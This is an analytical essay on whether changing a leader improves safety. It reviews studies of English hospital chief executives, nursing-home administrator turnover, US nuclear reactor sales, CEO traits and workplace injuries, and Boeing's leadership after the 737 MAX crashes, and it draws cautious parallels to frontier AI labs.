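Outsiders would need decades of records to tell whether a new leader had made a single frontier lab safer. Researchers who follow many organisations at once can collect that much evidence in a year or two. England's public hospitals suit this kind of research because they publish the same figures every year, and 12% to 25% of them change their chief executive annually.

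### Fourteen years of hospital records

In *The Role of Top Managers in the Public Sector*, Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019) studied how much top managers affect these hospitals' results. Their November 2024 revision covers 174 hospitals and 1,532 directors, including 272 chief executives, from financial years 2000/01 to 2013/14. The average hospital had 4,500 employees. A hospital's board chose its chief executive, who could lose the job if the hospital missed government targets.

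The revised version has six outcomes. Four are about money and efficiency: the financial surplus, waiting times, length of stay, and the share of patients treated without an overnight stay. The fifth is staff job satisfaction. The sixth is the only clinical outcome and the closest to a safety outcome. It is the rate of bloodstream infections from MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics and often spreads in hospitals.

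The average MRSA rate fell by 84% between 2001 and 2013, and waiting times nearly halved over the whole period. A hospital chief who took over in 2007 would almost certainly have seen both improve, even if they had done nothing about either.

### Separating the chief from the hospital

Janke and colleagues use a two-way fixed-effects model, which treats each result as a sum of separate parts:

yⱼₜ = ψⱼ + αᵢ + λₜ + βXⱼₜ + εⱼₜ

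Here yⱼₜ is the result at hospital j in year t, such as its infection rate. The hospital effect ψⱼ covers whatever stays the same about the hospital, such as its location. The director effect αᵢ stays with director i from job to job. The year effect λₜ captures national trends, Xⱼₜ stands for measured characteristics such as the number of beds and the age of the patients, and εⱼₜ is the error.

Researchers can separate ψ from α by following directors who change hospitals. Suppose national rates are steady and hospital A has 12 infections a year under Jones, then 10 under Smith. Smith moves to hospital B, which has 6 infections a year under Smith and 5 under the next director, Brown. Since Smith ran both hospitals, the difference of 4 between Smith's two results must come from the hospitals. Jones had 2 more infections a year than Smith at hospital A, and Brown had 1 fewer than Smith at hospital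 B, so Brown is better than Jones by 3, although they never ran the same hospital. Comparing Jones's 12 directly with Brown's 5 would give a difference of 7, which includes the 4 that comes from the hospitals.

About 30% of the directors in the sample moved at least once, which was enough to link all 174 hospitals in this way. Besides chief executives, the sample includes finance, nursing and other directors, partly because their moves add links.

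The model can handle good directors ending up at good hospitals, but its estimates will be wrong if directors tend to join hospitals that are already improving or that suit them unusually well. Janke and colleagues checked for both. They found no clear trend in the two years before directors moved. Results also rose about as much when directors moved from weak hospitals to strong ones as they fell when directors went the other way. If directors had been picking hospitals that suited them, the gains would have been larger than the losses.

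### What chiefs took with them

The table below shows the results for chief executives alone. The last column shows how well a chief executive's results at one hospital predict the same person's results at the next, where 1 would mean fully and 0 not at all.

| Outcome | Variation linked to the hospital | Variation linked to the chief | Carry-over to the next hospital (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
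| Financial surplus | 26.8% | 5.7% | 0.05 (0.13) |
| Waiting times | 30.3% | 5.4% | −0.03 (0.05) |
| Treatment without an overnight stay | 73.9% | −2.2% | −0.02 (0.08) |
| Length of stay | 39.6% | 4.9% | −0.01 (0.06) |
| MRSA infections | 23.4% | 8.9% | 0.03 (0.06) |
| Staff job satisfaction | 29.0% | 5.5% | 0.11 (0.09) |
| The chief's own pay | 20.7% | 35.3% | 0.73 (0.09) |

(A share can fall slightly below zero because the method calculates it from a covariance.)

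A 9% share for infections could matter to patients. If all of it were real and unrelated to the other parts of the model, a chief one standard deviation better than average would reduce the infection rate by about 0.3 standard deviations (the square root of 0.09), or about a quarter of the average rate over the period.

But much of that 9% is probably not real, because the estimate of a chief's effect includes whatever else happened at the hospital during the same years. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019), estimated effects for chiefs who had run two hospitals for at least two years each. It found that 28% of these chiefs had an effect on clinical results that was statistically significant at the 5% level. When the economists assigned the chiefs to hospitals at random and repeated the analysis 100 times, an average of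 32% had a significant effect, even though most had never run the hospitals they were assigned to.

This happens because a hospital's good and bad spells tend to last several years, and anyone whose name is attached to those years gets the credit or the blame. The same test would probably find "significant" effects for most heads of AI labs too.

The carry-over figures are a better test, because a chief's good luck at one hospital should not recur at the next. The results being compared also reflect each hospital's lasting strengths and weaknesses, so even a real chief effect would give a carry-over below 1. If chiefs really accounted for 9% of the variation in infections and hospitals for 23%, the carry-over should be about 9/(9 + 23), or 0.28, and a little less after allowing for chance. The estimate is 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.14, so the model's small chief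 effect on infections looks mostly like luck. The same reasoning holds for waiting times. The estimates for the surplus and job satisfaction are too imprecise to tell.

Besides MRSA, the earlier version covers emergency readmissions and deaths within 30 days of an emergency admission for a heart attack, a stroke or a broken hip. In that version, Janke and colleagues removed each hospital's lasting level before comparing each chief's spells at two hospitals. For the clinical measures together, the carry-over from one hospital to the next was −0.04, with a standard error of 0.10. Chiefs whose patients survived more often than expected at one hospital did not repeat this at the next.

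Infections did follow other directors slightly from one hospital to the next. Janke and colleagues estimated a carry-over of 0.09 (standard error 0.03) across all directors, and it came from nursing directors (0.15) and finance directors (0.14). A nursing director could plausibly affect how carefully staff wash their hands and insert drips, but it is harder to see how a finance director would. The pattern may therefore only mean that directors tend to move between similar hospitals. If the figure for nursing directors is real, a hospital's infections depend more on the manager closest to the work than on the chief executive. At an AI lab, that would be a reason to pay as much attention to a new head of safety as to a new chief executive.

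Hospital boards evidently believed that chiefs differ, since a chief who earned more than expected at one hospital usually did so at the next. Directors' pay rose by about £4,000 a year when they moved to another hospital, but that hospital's results did not improve after they arrived.

### Hospitals that changed chief and hospitals that did not

The fixed-effects model depends on many assumptions about how hospitals work, so Janke and colleagues also made a simpler comparison in the earlier version. They took about 200 changes of chief executive in which the hospital had not changed chief in the previous two years and the new chief stayed into a second year. They matched each hospital with one or three others that had kept their chief. The matches had to come from the same year and have the same status as a teaching hospital or not, a specialist hospital or not, and one given extra independence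 by the government or not. From those that qualified, they picked the hospitals closest in number of beds. They then compared how much each group's results had changed from the year before the appointment to the year after it.

Clinical results improved by 0.128 standard deviations at hospitals with a new chief and by 0.103 at the comparison hospitals, three of which were matched to each hospital with a new chief. The difference rounds to 0.026, with a standard error of 0.036, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.10. An effect at the top of that range would mean about three fewer deaths per thousand heart attack patients, from an average of 73. The comparison therefore rules out a dramatic improvement but not a modest one. The true range is probably wider, because the calculation treats each hospital's five clinical measures as independent.

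The economists did not match hospitals on their recent results, so regression to the mean could have made the new chiefs look more effective than they were. But before the change of chief, results had changed about as much in both groups of hospitals, except that staffing and equipment had grown more at those about to get a new chief.

The only sign of an effect was in staff job satisfaction, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations at hospitals with a new chief and by 0.31 at the hospitals matched to them one to one. The difference is just short of the usual level of significance (p = 0.07) and shrinks when each hospital with a new chief is matched to three others (p = 0.14). This is weak evidence that turnover itself is disruptive, whoever the new leader is.

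The matched comparison could show an average effect near zero even if half the new chiefs made their hospitals much safer and half made them much more dangerous. The carry-over figures partly address this problem because they would reveal chiefs who were consistently good or bad, but they would still miss a chief who is good at only one kind of hospital.

Janke and colleagues looked for such cases by testing 80 combinations of a chief's background, a type of hospital and an outcome. At teaching hospitals, chiefs with clinical training had clinical results that were better by 0.20 standard deviations, as Hambrick and Mason would predict. But chiefs with private-sector experience did about as well there (0.21), which Hambrick and Mason would not obviously predict. Seven of the 80 combinations were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about four.

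### Is central control the reason?

One objection is that hospital chiefs in England had too little discretion to make a difference. The government set the targets, published ratings from 2001 and fixed the pay of doctors and nurses nationally. Janke and colleagues suggest that a sensible chief in this position might have tried mainly to keep bad news from reaching the health secretary.

The infection figures fit this explanation. In 2004 the health department told hospitals to halve MRSA bloodstream infections by 2008. By 2013 the rate had fallen sharply and the differences between hospitals had almost disappeared, with the standard deviation down from 9.2 in 2001 to 1.7. If the target and the attention it drew forced the worst hospitals to catch up, a good chief had little left to improve. National trends and measured characteristics account for 52% of the variation in infections in the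 chief executives' sample, almost six times the share linked to the chiefs.

Government ownership cannot be the whole explanation. Research by Cristóbal Otero and Pablo Muñoz, which Janke and colleagues cite, found that performance improved in Chile's public hospitals after a reform brought in younger chiefs with management training, who mostly replaced doctors. The English reforms gave more freedom and higher pay to much the same group of managers. Choosing a different kind of person may therefore change a lot, even if replacing one career health-service manager with another changes little.

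Chiefs also may not have stayed long enough to change outcomes. The average chief executive spent 4.1 years at a hospital, while senior doctors usually stay much longer. Hospitals whose chiefs stayed longer had more satisfied staff and somewhat better finances, but not fewer infections. Boards may have kept the chiefs whose hospitals were already doing well, so this does not show that keeping a chief longer improves a hospital.

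A hospital's size and complexity would limit a chief executive under any owner. Surgeons, nurses and laboratories do separate but connected work that a chief executive cannot easily check. Janke and colleagues contrast their results with evidence that managers affect smaller public bodies, such as schools and Italian social security offices. They also cite a 2003 study by Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar as a contrast, which found that top managers at large American companies carried their style from firm to firm. That study is weaker counterevidence than it seems, because it used the kind of statistical tests that found effects even for randomly assigned hospital chiefs. However, Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether a manager's effects carried over.

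Central control probably explains much of the result for infections, which had a strong national target. It is a less convincing explanation for deaths after a heart attack or stroke, which were not among the government's main targets for most of the period. The doctors' independence is a more likely reason for that result.

AI labs, like these hospitals, employ many highly skilled staff whose work the chief executive cannot fully judge. But a lab's chief executive can decide more. OpenAI's can hold back a model, while a hospital's cannot stop admitting people with heart attacks. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have also been in charge for longer than most hospital chiefs. The English results therefore probably underestimate how much a lab's leader can change release decisions and safety spending. They may be a better guide to the incident rate, which depends on thousands of smaller decisions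 by other people.

The comparison with Chile suggests that the new leader's background may matter. Koray Kavukcuoglu had helped run Google DeepMind for years, so his promotion is more like the typical English appointment. A lab that replaced a product manager with a safety researcher would be closer to the Chilean case.

Nobody can repeat the hospital study on AI labs today, because no chief executive has linked two of the big labs by moving from one to the other. Safety researchers and managers do move between labs, as John Schulman did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. If the labs published comparable incident figures, researchers could at least begin to study whether results follow these people.

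### Nursing homes that keep losing their administrator

Research on American nursing homes seems to contradict the hospital results. In *Administrator Turnover and Quality of Care in Nursing Homes*, Castle (2001) studied 420 homes and found that administrators, who run the homes from day to day, turned over at an average rate of 43% a year. Castle linked high turnover to worse care, including more catheter use and more failings on inspection.

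Later researchers found the same pattern. I Advance Senior Care's *Administrator turnover affects quality* describes a study in which administrator turnover mattered more to the quality of care than a home's size or location. Abt Global's *Association Between Staff Turnover and Nursing Home Quality* used payroll records, which are more reliable than a survey, from 13,631 homes and counted an average of one departing administrator per home.

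With so many homes, researchers can measure the link very precisely. HCPLive's *Staff Turnover Rates in Nursing Homes Linked to Lower Quality of Care* reports that a 10-percentage-point increase in administrator turnover was associated with a 0.019 lower quality score, with a confidence interval from 0.014 to 0.024. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the link, but many other explanations remain possible.

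Poor care could cause the turnover. An owner may dismiss the administrator after a bad inspection, and a competent administrator may leave a home that is getting worse. Poor care and turnover could also share a cause, such as an owner who underpays everyone. That owner's home would lose administrators and nurses and neglect its residents even if the departures themselves did no harm.

The timing of departures helps a little in separating cause from effect. *Health Care Staff Turnover and Quality of Care at Nursing Homes* used weekly data on 13,826 homes from April 2017 to December 2019. Homes where more of the nursing staff were new in the two weeks before an inspection did worse on it, after adjusting for administrator turnover and the number of staff. The inspection can't have caused departures that came before it. But a home already in decline may lose staff first and fail its inspection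 afterwards, so the order of events doesn't prove that turnover caused the poor results.

Better evidence would come from studying administrators who left for reasons unrelated to the home, such as illness or a spouse's new job. If care got worse after those departures too, turnover would be the likely cause. Until someone does such a study, the safest reading is that turnover worsens care and poor care also leads to turnover, and that the figures overstate the harm a departure does.

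The hospital and nursing-home findings can be reconciled because the studies made different comparisons. Castle and others compared homes that lose administrators often with homes that rarely do. Janke and colleagues compared hospitals before and after a single change, and their matched comparison left out hospitals that changed chiefs repeatedly. A single orderly handover may do little harm even if getting a new boss every two years does a lot. Nursing homes are also far smaller than hospitals, so an administrator who leaves is more likely to be the person who knew which residents needed watching.

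An AI lab is closer in size to a hospital than to a nursing home, but some of its teams are small enough to make the nursing home comparison useful. OpenAI's safety teams changed leaders several times between 2024 and 2026. Researchers have paid less attention to leaders below the top in nursing homes too. Kwon, Bowblis and colleagues (2025) note in *Nursing Home Leadership Turnover and Its Association With Star Ratings* that turnover among directors of nursing has been studied much less than turnover among administrators.

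### Nuclear reactors with new owners

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, but the new owners had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut spending on safety.

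Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that utilities kept. This difference-in-differences design relies on national trends having affected both groups equally. The sales followed changes in electricity policy rather than a run of accidents, so regression to the mean is less of a worry than it is after a dismissal.

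The safety measures were unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction (called initiating events), fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation dose. Hausman reports that all four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, though the estimates are noisy because such events are rare. The sold reactors also produced more electricity, and Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram separately estimated the increase at 10 percentage points. More running time gives more opportunity for something to go wrong, so the safety improvement relative to use would be even larger.

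Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller and less significant effect on initiating events. Without the data from 2008 and 2009, the effect was not significant. Half of the sales had taken place by 2001, so a benefit that depends on those two years either took a long time to appear or is a coincidence. The evidence better supports the more cautious conclusion of Hausman's (2011) working paper, that safety did not get worse and in some cases improved. That conclusion is still of some interest because many people had expected profit-seeking owners to make the plants more dangerous.

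Hausman suggests that the new owners had a strong commercial reason to be careful. A running reactor produces electricity very cheaply, so its owner loses a large profit each day it is unexpectedly shut down. A utility that could recover its costs through regulated prices had less to lose from a shutdown. In this explanation, better maintenance raised both output and safety.

That explanation depends on a regulator who can close an unsafe plant. Hausman stresses this because the law limits what an owner must pay after a catastrophic accident, which leaves the owner with too little incentive to avoid one. The result might not hold under looser regulation, or for a plant that is about to close anyway, whose owner has little reason to pay for repairs.

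It is unclear how much any improvement depended on who ran the plants. Hausman compares owners, and doesn't separate plants that kept their managers from plants that replaced them. Reactor operators in the United States hold licences for a particular plant, so a new owner could not quickly replace everyone in the control room. If most plant managers stayed too, any improvement came from the changed incentives or the new owner's methods. The managers themselves could be the reason if the new owners brought in their own. Someone could check this with a list of plant managers and the dates they served.

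Incident counts are as suspect here as at AI labs. Bizet (2017) found that French nuclear plants under closer local monitoring followed incident-reporting rules more fully but did not take more care over safety. Initiating events are probably the most trustworthy of Hausman's measures, because it is hard to hide that a reactor has stopped producing power.

Like nuclear plants, frontier labs are under commercial pressure, their worst possible accidents are too rare to count, and much of the damage would fall on other people. But a safety failure at a lab does not automatically cut off its income. When OpenAI stopped training its best models in September 2026, customers could still use ChatGPT, whereas a plant's owner has no electricity to sell from a reactor that is shut down. Permanent government inspectors work at every American nuclear plant, and no frontier lab has anything comparable.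 A new owner or chief executive at a lab would therefore have less reason to be careful than the companies that bought the reactors.

Hausman's warning about plants near closure may be the most relevant part for AI. A lab running out of money, or expecting a rival to make its models worthless within months, has little to gain from safety work that takes several years to bring benefits. Boards are also especially likely to replace the chief executive of such a company. If safety then got worse, people would blame the new chief executive for a decline that the company's prospects had made likely under any leader.

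## Workplace injuries: what kind of chief executive goes with safer firms

Between 1996 and 2011, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the main American workplace safety regulator, collected injury records from about 80,000 workplaces a year. Economists have since used these records to compare the chief executives of hundreds of companies. They have mostly studied what kind of chief executive runs a firm with few injuries. Far fewer have tested whether injuries change when a firm replaces its chief executive.

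### Generalists, chairs and flood survivors

In *Leading safely*, Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues (2025) studied chief executives with broad experience. They scored each chief executive on the number of jobs, firms and industries in their career, and on whether they had led another company or worked for a conglomerate. Those who scored above that year's median counted as generalists. The sample had 64,530 yearly records from workplaces of large American companies between 2002 and 2011. These workplaces averaged 7.7 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. Workplaces under generalists had 0.98 fewer per 100 than those under other chief executives, a difference equal to 12.72% of the average.

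That figure gives every workplace equal weight, so a retailer with hundreds of shops affects it far more than a manufacturer with two plants. When Zhang and colleagues first averaged injury rates across the workplaces within each firm, firms led by generalists had 0.48 fewer injuries per 100 workers, a difference equal to about 9% of the average firm's rate.

They compared firms in the same industry and year, and adjusted for size, debt and other finances. Comparing firms within the same year matters because the average injury rate fell from 8.7 in 2002 to 3.8 in 2011.

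In *Ruthless exploiters or ethical guardians of the workforce?* (2022), Haga, Huhtamäki and Sundvik studied chiefs' power instead, using 31,924 yearly workplace records from the same decade. They called a chief structurally powerful if the chief also chaired the board. Firms with such chiefs had 1.75 fewer injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, according to Safety+Health's *Powerful CEOs seem to be better positioned to foster safe workplaces* (2021). Firms run by their founders had more injuries and illnesses. Haga and colleagues reason that powerful chiefs can get employees to take safety seriously and that chiefs benefit personally from a low injury rate. But that benefit also gives chiefs a reason to discourage people from reporting injuries.

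Zhang and colleagues also checked this and found almost no difference. In their firms, having a chief executive who also chaired the board went with 0.06 more injuries per 100 workers (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.32). Both teams used OSHA records from 2002 to 2011, but their samples and adjustments differed. Because those choices can shrink the result from 1.75 to about zero, it is a poor reason to make a chief executive chair of the board.

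In *CEOs who experience natural disasters are more likely to lead safer workplaces*, Magnan, Qiu and Wang traced where more than 500 chief executives had lived between the ages of 5 and 15 and how much damage natural disasters did there. Firms whose chiefs were in the top tenth for disaster damage had about 24% fewer injuries than comparable firms. The researchers suggest that living through a disaster makes people more concerned for others. The link was stronger where the chief had more power relative to the board, as one would expect if leaders matter more when they have more discretion.

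Zhang and colleagues found that a generalist chief executive made more difference in competitive markets, even though competition is supposed to reduce a chief executive's discretion. One extra point on their experience index was associated with 0.51 fewer injuries where competition was strong and 0.18 fewer where it was weak. Competition may lead firms to overwork people, which would give a careful chief executive more injuries to prevent. If so, a race between AI labs could make the choice of leader more important, although warehouse work is very different from AI research.

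Zhang and colleagues also cite research that found chief executives put more weight on safety when the firm owes them a large pension or deferred salary. They may lose that money if the firm goes bankrupt, so they have a financial reason to avoid costly accidents. The research also found that some kinds of share-based pay may encourage safety violations.

Researchers keep linking more CEO traits to workplace injuries. In *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?*, Chen, Ofosu and colleagues found more injuries under overconfident CEOs. *Are employees safer when the CEO looks greedy?* (2024) reports safer workplaces under CEOs who seem greedy. Several of these studies use the same ten years of OSHA records. With so many traits tested, some will look significant by chance, and journals are less likely to publish tests that find no effect.

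### Boards choose chiefs who suit their plans

Even if all these links are real, they do not show that hiring a generalist would reduce injuries, because a board may choose a chief executive to carry out plans it has already made. For example, a manufacturer that has decided to buy machines to lift heavy loads might hire a generalist to reorganise its plants. Injuries would then fall no matter which chief executive carried out the plan.

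The same problem affects the explanation that Zhang and colleagues prefer. They found that sales per employee were 4.7% lower under generalists, and production per employee 6.2% lower, which they interpret as lighter workloads. A generalist may have eased the pace of work, or the board may have decided to hire more staff before it chose the chief executive, or the firm may always have worked that way. The main comparison cannot separate these possibilities because it compares different firms, unlike the fixed-effects model in the hospital study, which followed managers from one employer to the next.

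Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and tried to deal with it by examining firms that actually changed their chief.

### What happened when the chief changed

They looked separately at firms that replaced a non-generalist chief executive with a generalist and firms that did the opposite. They paired each firm with a similar one from the same year, matching on industry, size, debt, physical assets and investment. This left only 24 pairs for the first kind of change and 33 for the second. They compared injury rates in the three years before the change with rates in the year of the change and the three years after it.

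The paper also repeats the test using only departures for reasons such as retirement, illness, death or a better job, which were unrelated to the chief executive's performance or to violations. The confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

| New chief | Departures included | Difference in injuries per 100 workers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
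| Generalist replaces non-generalist | All | −1.08 | −2.05 to −0.11 |
| Generalist replaces non-generalist | Unrelated to performance or violations | −1.63 | −2.75 to −0.52 |
| Non-generalist replaces generalist | All | +0.85 | −0.06 to +1.76 |
| Non-generalist replaces generalist | Unrelated to performance or violations | +0.59 | −0.49 to +1.67 |

All four estimates are in the direction that Zhang and colleagues expected. The second is the best evidence in this research that a change of chief executive can reduce injuries, but it is suspiciously large. It is more than three times the ordinary gap between generalists' firms and others, which was 0.48, and a new generalist should not normally have that large an effect within a few years. In a small sample, only big estimates reach statistical significance, so those that do are usually too big.

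The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well. Zhang and colleagues grouped their data by firm and year to calculate the standard errors, which seems to treat each year at the same firm as independent evidence. A foundry that was dangerous in 2005 is likely to have still been dangerous in 2006, so the 229 yearly observations behind the first estimate contain much less information than 229 separate firms would.

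The results table lists a combined term for firms that changed their chief and the years after the change, but no separate term for either. If the regression left those terms out, part of the estimate could reflect that the firms that changed their chief had fewer injuries than their matched firms all along. The matching also didn't account for earlier injury rates, so regression to the mean could have made some new chiefs' safety records look better.

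Restricting the test to changes caused by retirement, illness and similar events makes the timing of the change less suspect, but doesn't address the choice of successor. A board that loses its chief executive to a heart attack still decides whom to hire, and may choose a generalist because it already plans to reorganise the plants.

When generalists left for reasons unrelated to performance, the rise in injuries was too small to distinguish from zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the departing generalists had left good safety policies behind. That is plausible, but the result could equally be due to chance.

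Even if one accepts these estimates, replacing a chief did not make firms safer on average. Weighting the two estimates for all departures by the number of pairs gives

(24 × −1.08 + 33 × 0.85) / 57 ≈ 0.04.

The improvements and deteriorations almost exactly cancel out. As with the hospitals, there may be real effects in both directions even when the average is near zero. Predicting a new chief's effect on safety therefore requires knowing how that person differs from the last one.

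*Doctoral thesis* (2021), Hanken School of Economics' summary of Huhtamäki's research, says that injuries decrease when a chief executive's power increases. This may not be evidence about changes of leadership, because a firm can give its existing chief executive more power by also making them chair of the board.

### How much of a chief's record is luck

Researchers have argued for decades about the "CEO effect", the share of differences in firms' performance attributable to who is in charge. In 2014 Markus Fitza argued that luck alone could produce most of the effect earlier studies had reported.

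A simple case shows why. Imagine firms whose yearly profits are pure luck, with no connection between one year and the next. Each firm has K chiefs in a row, and each chief serves for T years. Some chiefs will have better averages than others by chance, and the expected share of all variation that a simple calculation attributes to them is

(K − 1) / (K × T).

With three chiefs who serve five years each, this is 2/15, or about 13%, even though no chief has had any effect. With five chiefs who serve three years each, it is 4/15, or about 27%. Chiefs will seem more important the more often firms change them.

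Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that Fitza had overstated the role of chance. They used a multilevel model, which estimates how much chief executives' results differ beyond what random variation would produce. They concluded that the CEO effect was much larger than chance could explain. Fitza answered that the effect was still mostly chance.

Quigley and Graffin are right that a good method should not credit chiefs with random differences. In the imaginary firms, five-year averages vary by a fifth as much as yearly profits, so a researcher can subtract that fifth and attribute only the rest to the chiefs. But this works only if one year's luck is unrelated to the next year's. An oil company can have four good years because oil is expensive, and whoever runs it then will look talented. Such runs of luck also made hospital chiefs look influential at hospitals they had never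 run. A model can allow for these runs, but the estimated CEO effect then depends on how long the researcher thinks luck lasts.

The dispute is about financial performance, so neither side's figure applies directly to safety. Even a large CEO effect would show only that some chief executives do better than others. A board would still have to work out in advance which candidate would do well.

### Chiefs in hospital

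In a study published in 2020, Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon used a cleaner test, examining what happened to Danish firms when the chief executive was hospitalised. Illness does not depend on the board's plans, and the firm has the same chief executive before and after, so hiring and firing decisions are unlikely to distort the result.

Firms' profitability fell and their investment changed when their chief executive was in hospital. Hospital stays by other senior managers had no similar effect. The chief executive mattered more in growing firms and in industries that depend heavily on skilled staff, and AI labs fit both descriptions.

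Bennedsen and colleagues' study of firms whose chief executives fell ill is stronger evidence that chief executives matter than anything in the injury studies, but it measured profit and investment rather than safety. It also measured what a firm loses while its chief executive is away, which could be very different from what it gains by hiring someone else. The test is also imperfect, since a chief executive may fall ill because the firm is in trouble.

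A sudden death comes closer to leadership turnover, because somebody has to take over permanently. Das (2024), in *Do ESG Pillar Scores Affect CEO Turnovers?*, classes departures through death or long illness as involuntary and considers them very unlikely to reflect a chief executive's competence. *Executive Turnover* (2019) studies 516 unexpected deaths of top managers at Danish firms between 1995 and 2007, and reports that the firms performed worse afterwards. This supports the view that turnover itself does harm, at least when nobody has had time to prepare for it.

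Researchers could probably run a similar test on safety in Denmark. *Neighborhood CEOs*, by Amore, Bennedsen and Larsen, already links Danish chiefs to a regulator's view of working conditions at their firms. It found better conditions where the chief lived near the firm and had neighbourly values, especially where the chief's children went to school with the employees' children. Adding chiefs' hospital stays or deaths to such data could show whether conditions got worse while the chief was absent.

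However, even if a chief executive matters a great deal to safety, injuries might not change during a short absence, such as a hospital stay. Machine guards stay in place, and so do the supervisors who insist that people use them. Profits, by contrast, can suffer within weeks if nobody signs a contract.

### The managers in between

Sean Tucker and colleagues at two Canadian universities studied how a chief executive's attitude to safety reaches the people who might get hurt. They surveyed 2,714 employees, 1,398 supervisors and 229 senior managers in 54 organisations with 15 to 3,085 employees each (Tucker and Germain, 2017, *New Research*).

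OHS Insider's *Study shows CEOs indirectly influence safety culture worker injuries* reports that the chief executive's influence was indirect. When senior managers thought the chief executive cared about safety, supervisors had a better opinion of the organisation's approach to it. When supervisors had a better opinion of that approach, workers reported more support from them, and workers who felt supported had fewer injuries. Tucker and Germain conclude that focusing too much on the chief executive can make it harder to understand what keeps workers safe.

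Influence weakens as it passes through several people. If the chief affected injuries only through these three links, and each link had a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the chief's attitude and injuries would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13. A correlation of 0.5 at each link would be strong for a survey of this kind.

The survey can suggest possible causes better than it can establish them. Workers with a recent injury may blame their supervisor, so the last link could run in the opposite direction. And although thousands of people answered, they worked for only 54 organisations, so any comparison of chief executives has a sample of 54.

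If Tucker and colleagues are right, a new chief who keeps the same senior managers and supervisors will change safety slowly. Losing several safety managers could do more damage than losing the chief, because the chief influences workers through the managers in between. *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility* (Zhang, 2025) gives this some support. It found fewer injuries at firms whose top lawyer belonged to senior management, although safer firms may be more likely to promote their lawyers.

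A court ruling provides better evidence. In January 2009, Delaware's supreme court decided that executives who are not directors owe shareholders the same duties as directors, which made these executives easier to sue. *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) compared workplaces of companies incorporated in Delaware with similar workplaces of companies incorporated elsewhere. Injury rates in the two groups followed the same trend for the three years before the ruling. In the two years after it, the rate at the Delaware companies fell by about 8% to 11% relative to the others.

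The fall was larger at companies where none of the executives responsible for managing risk, such as the chief lawyer and the finance chief, sat on the board. The ruling affected these executives most because board members already had these duties. It made little difference to chief executives, who nearly always sit on the board. The financial crisis happened at around the same time, but Shen and colleagues found no sign that it had affected Delaware companies differently.

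Firms can also become safer after a change of owner. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* reports a large and lasting fall in injury rates after investment firms bought publicly traded companies. Buyouts often bring new policies and a new structure too, so it is hard to tell how much any new managers contributed, as with the American reactors.

The Delaware ruling changed safety by about as much as the gap between firms led by generalist chief executives and other firms, without replacing anyone. But it made executives answerable to shareholders, who lose money when injuries lead to fines, lawsuits and lost production. Executives would have less reason to prevent harm their company never has to pay for.

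## Boeing, BP and Alcoa: new chief executives and industrial accidents

Statistical studies of injuries cover hundreds of chief executives but show little about what any of them did. The aircraft maker Boeing and the oil company BP each had a major accident within about four years of appointing a chief executive who promised to put safety first. Official investigators then read the companies' internal records and questioned their staff. The aluminium producer Alcoa is the usual example of a company where a new chief executive improved safety, though most of the evidence comes from the company and its admirers.

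### Boeing replaces Dennis Muilenburg

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software acted on a wrong reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, and on 23 December 2019 Boeing's board removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg.

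Boeing had launched the MAX in 2011 under Jim McNerney. Muilenburg succeeded him as chief executive in 2015, while engineers were still developing the aircraft. In a 2020 report, the US House transportation committee blamed cost and schedule pressure, mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react, concealment, and weak government oversight. Muilenburg shares responsibility for the aircraft, but he inherited the project and its deadline.

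His successor, David Calhoun, started in January 2020 and promised staff that Boeing would win back trust by being more open. His appointment was hardly a fresh start, because he had been a director since 2009 and had helped to oversee the whole MAX programme.

Several of Boeing's best-known reforms date from 2019, before Calhoun became chief executive, according to a timeline in *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, an expert panel's report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). That year the board set up a permanent safety committee and decided that all engineers would report up to the chief engineer. Boeing also opened "Speak Up", a confidential online channel for reporting concerns. Calhoun chaired the board from late 2019, so he may have supported some of these changes as a director. As chief executive, he added a chief aerospace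 safety officer and separated the staff who do certification work for the FAA from the design engineers.

Boeing also adopted a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing hazards before they cause accidents. In 2009 it had told the FAA that it expected the benefits to be "small", and in 2015 it pledged to introduce such a system as part of a legal settlement. The idea therefore came from the regulator, two chief executives before Calhoun.

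### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, almost four years into Calhoun's tenure, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage that some airlines use for an extra exit. Eight people had minor injuries. The aircraft had left the factory about three months earlier without the four bolts that hold the plug in place.

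The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, traced the error to Boeing's factory at Renton, near Seattle. Workers opened the plug on 18 September 2023 so that others could repair some rivets, according to NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). Nobody filled in the form that Boeing required for removing parts. Someone closed the plug the next day without the bolts, and no inspector checked it because there was no form.

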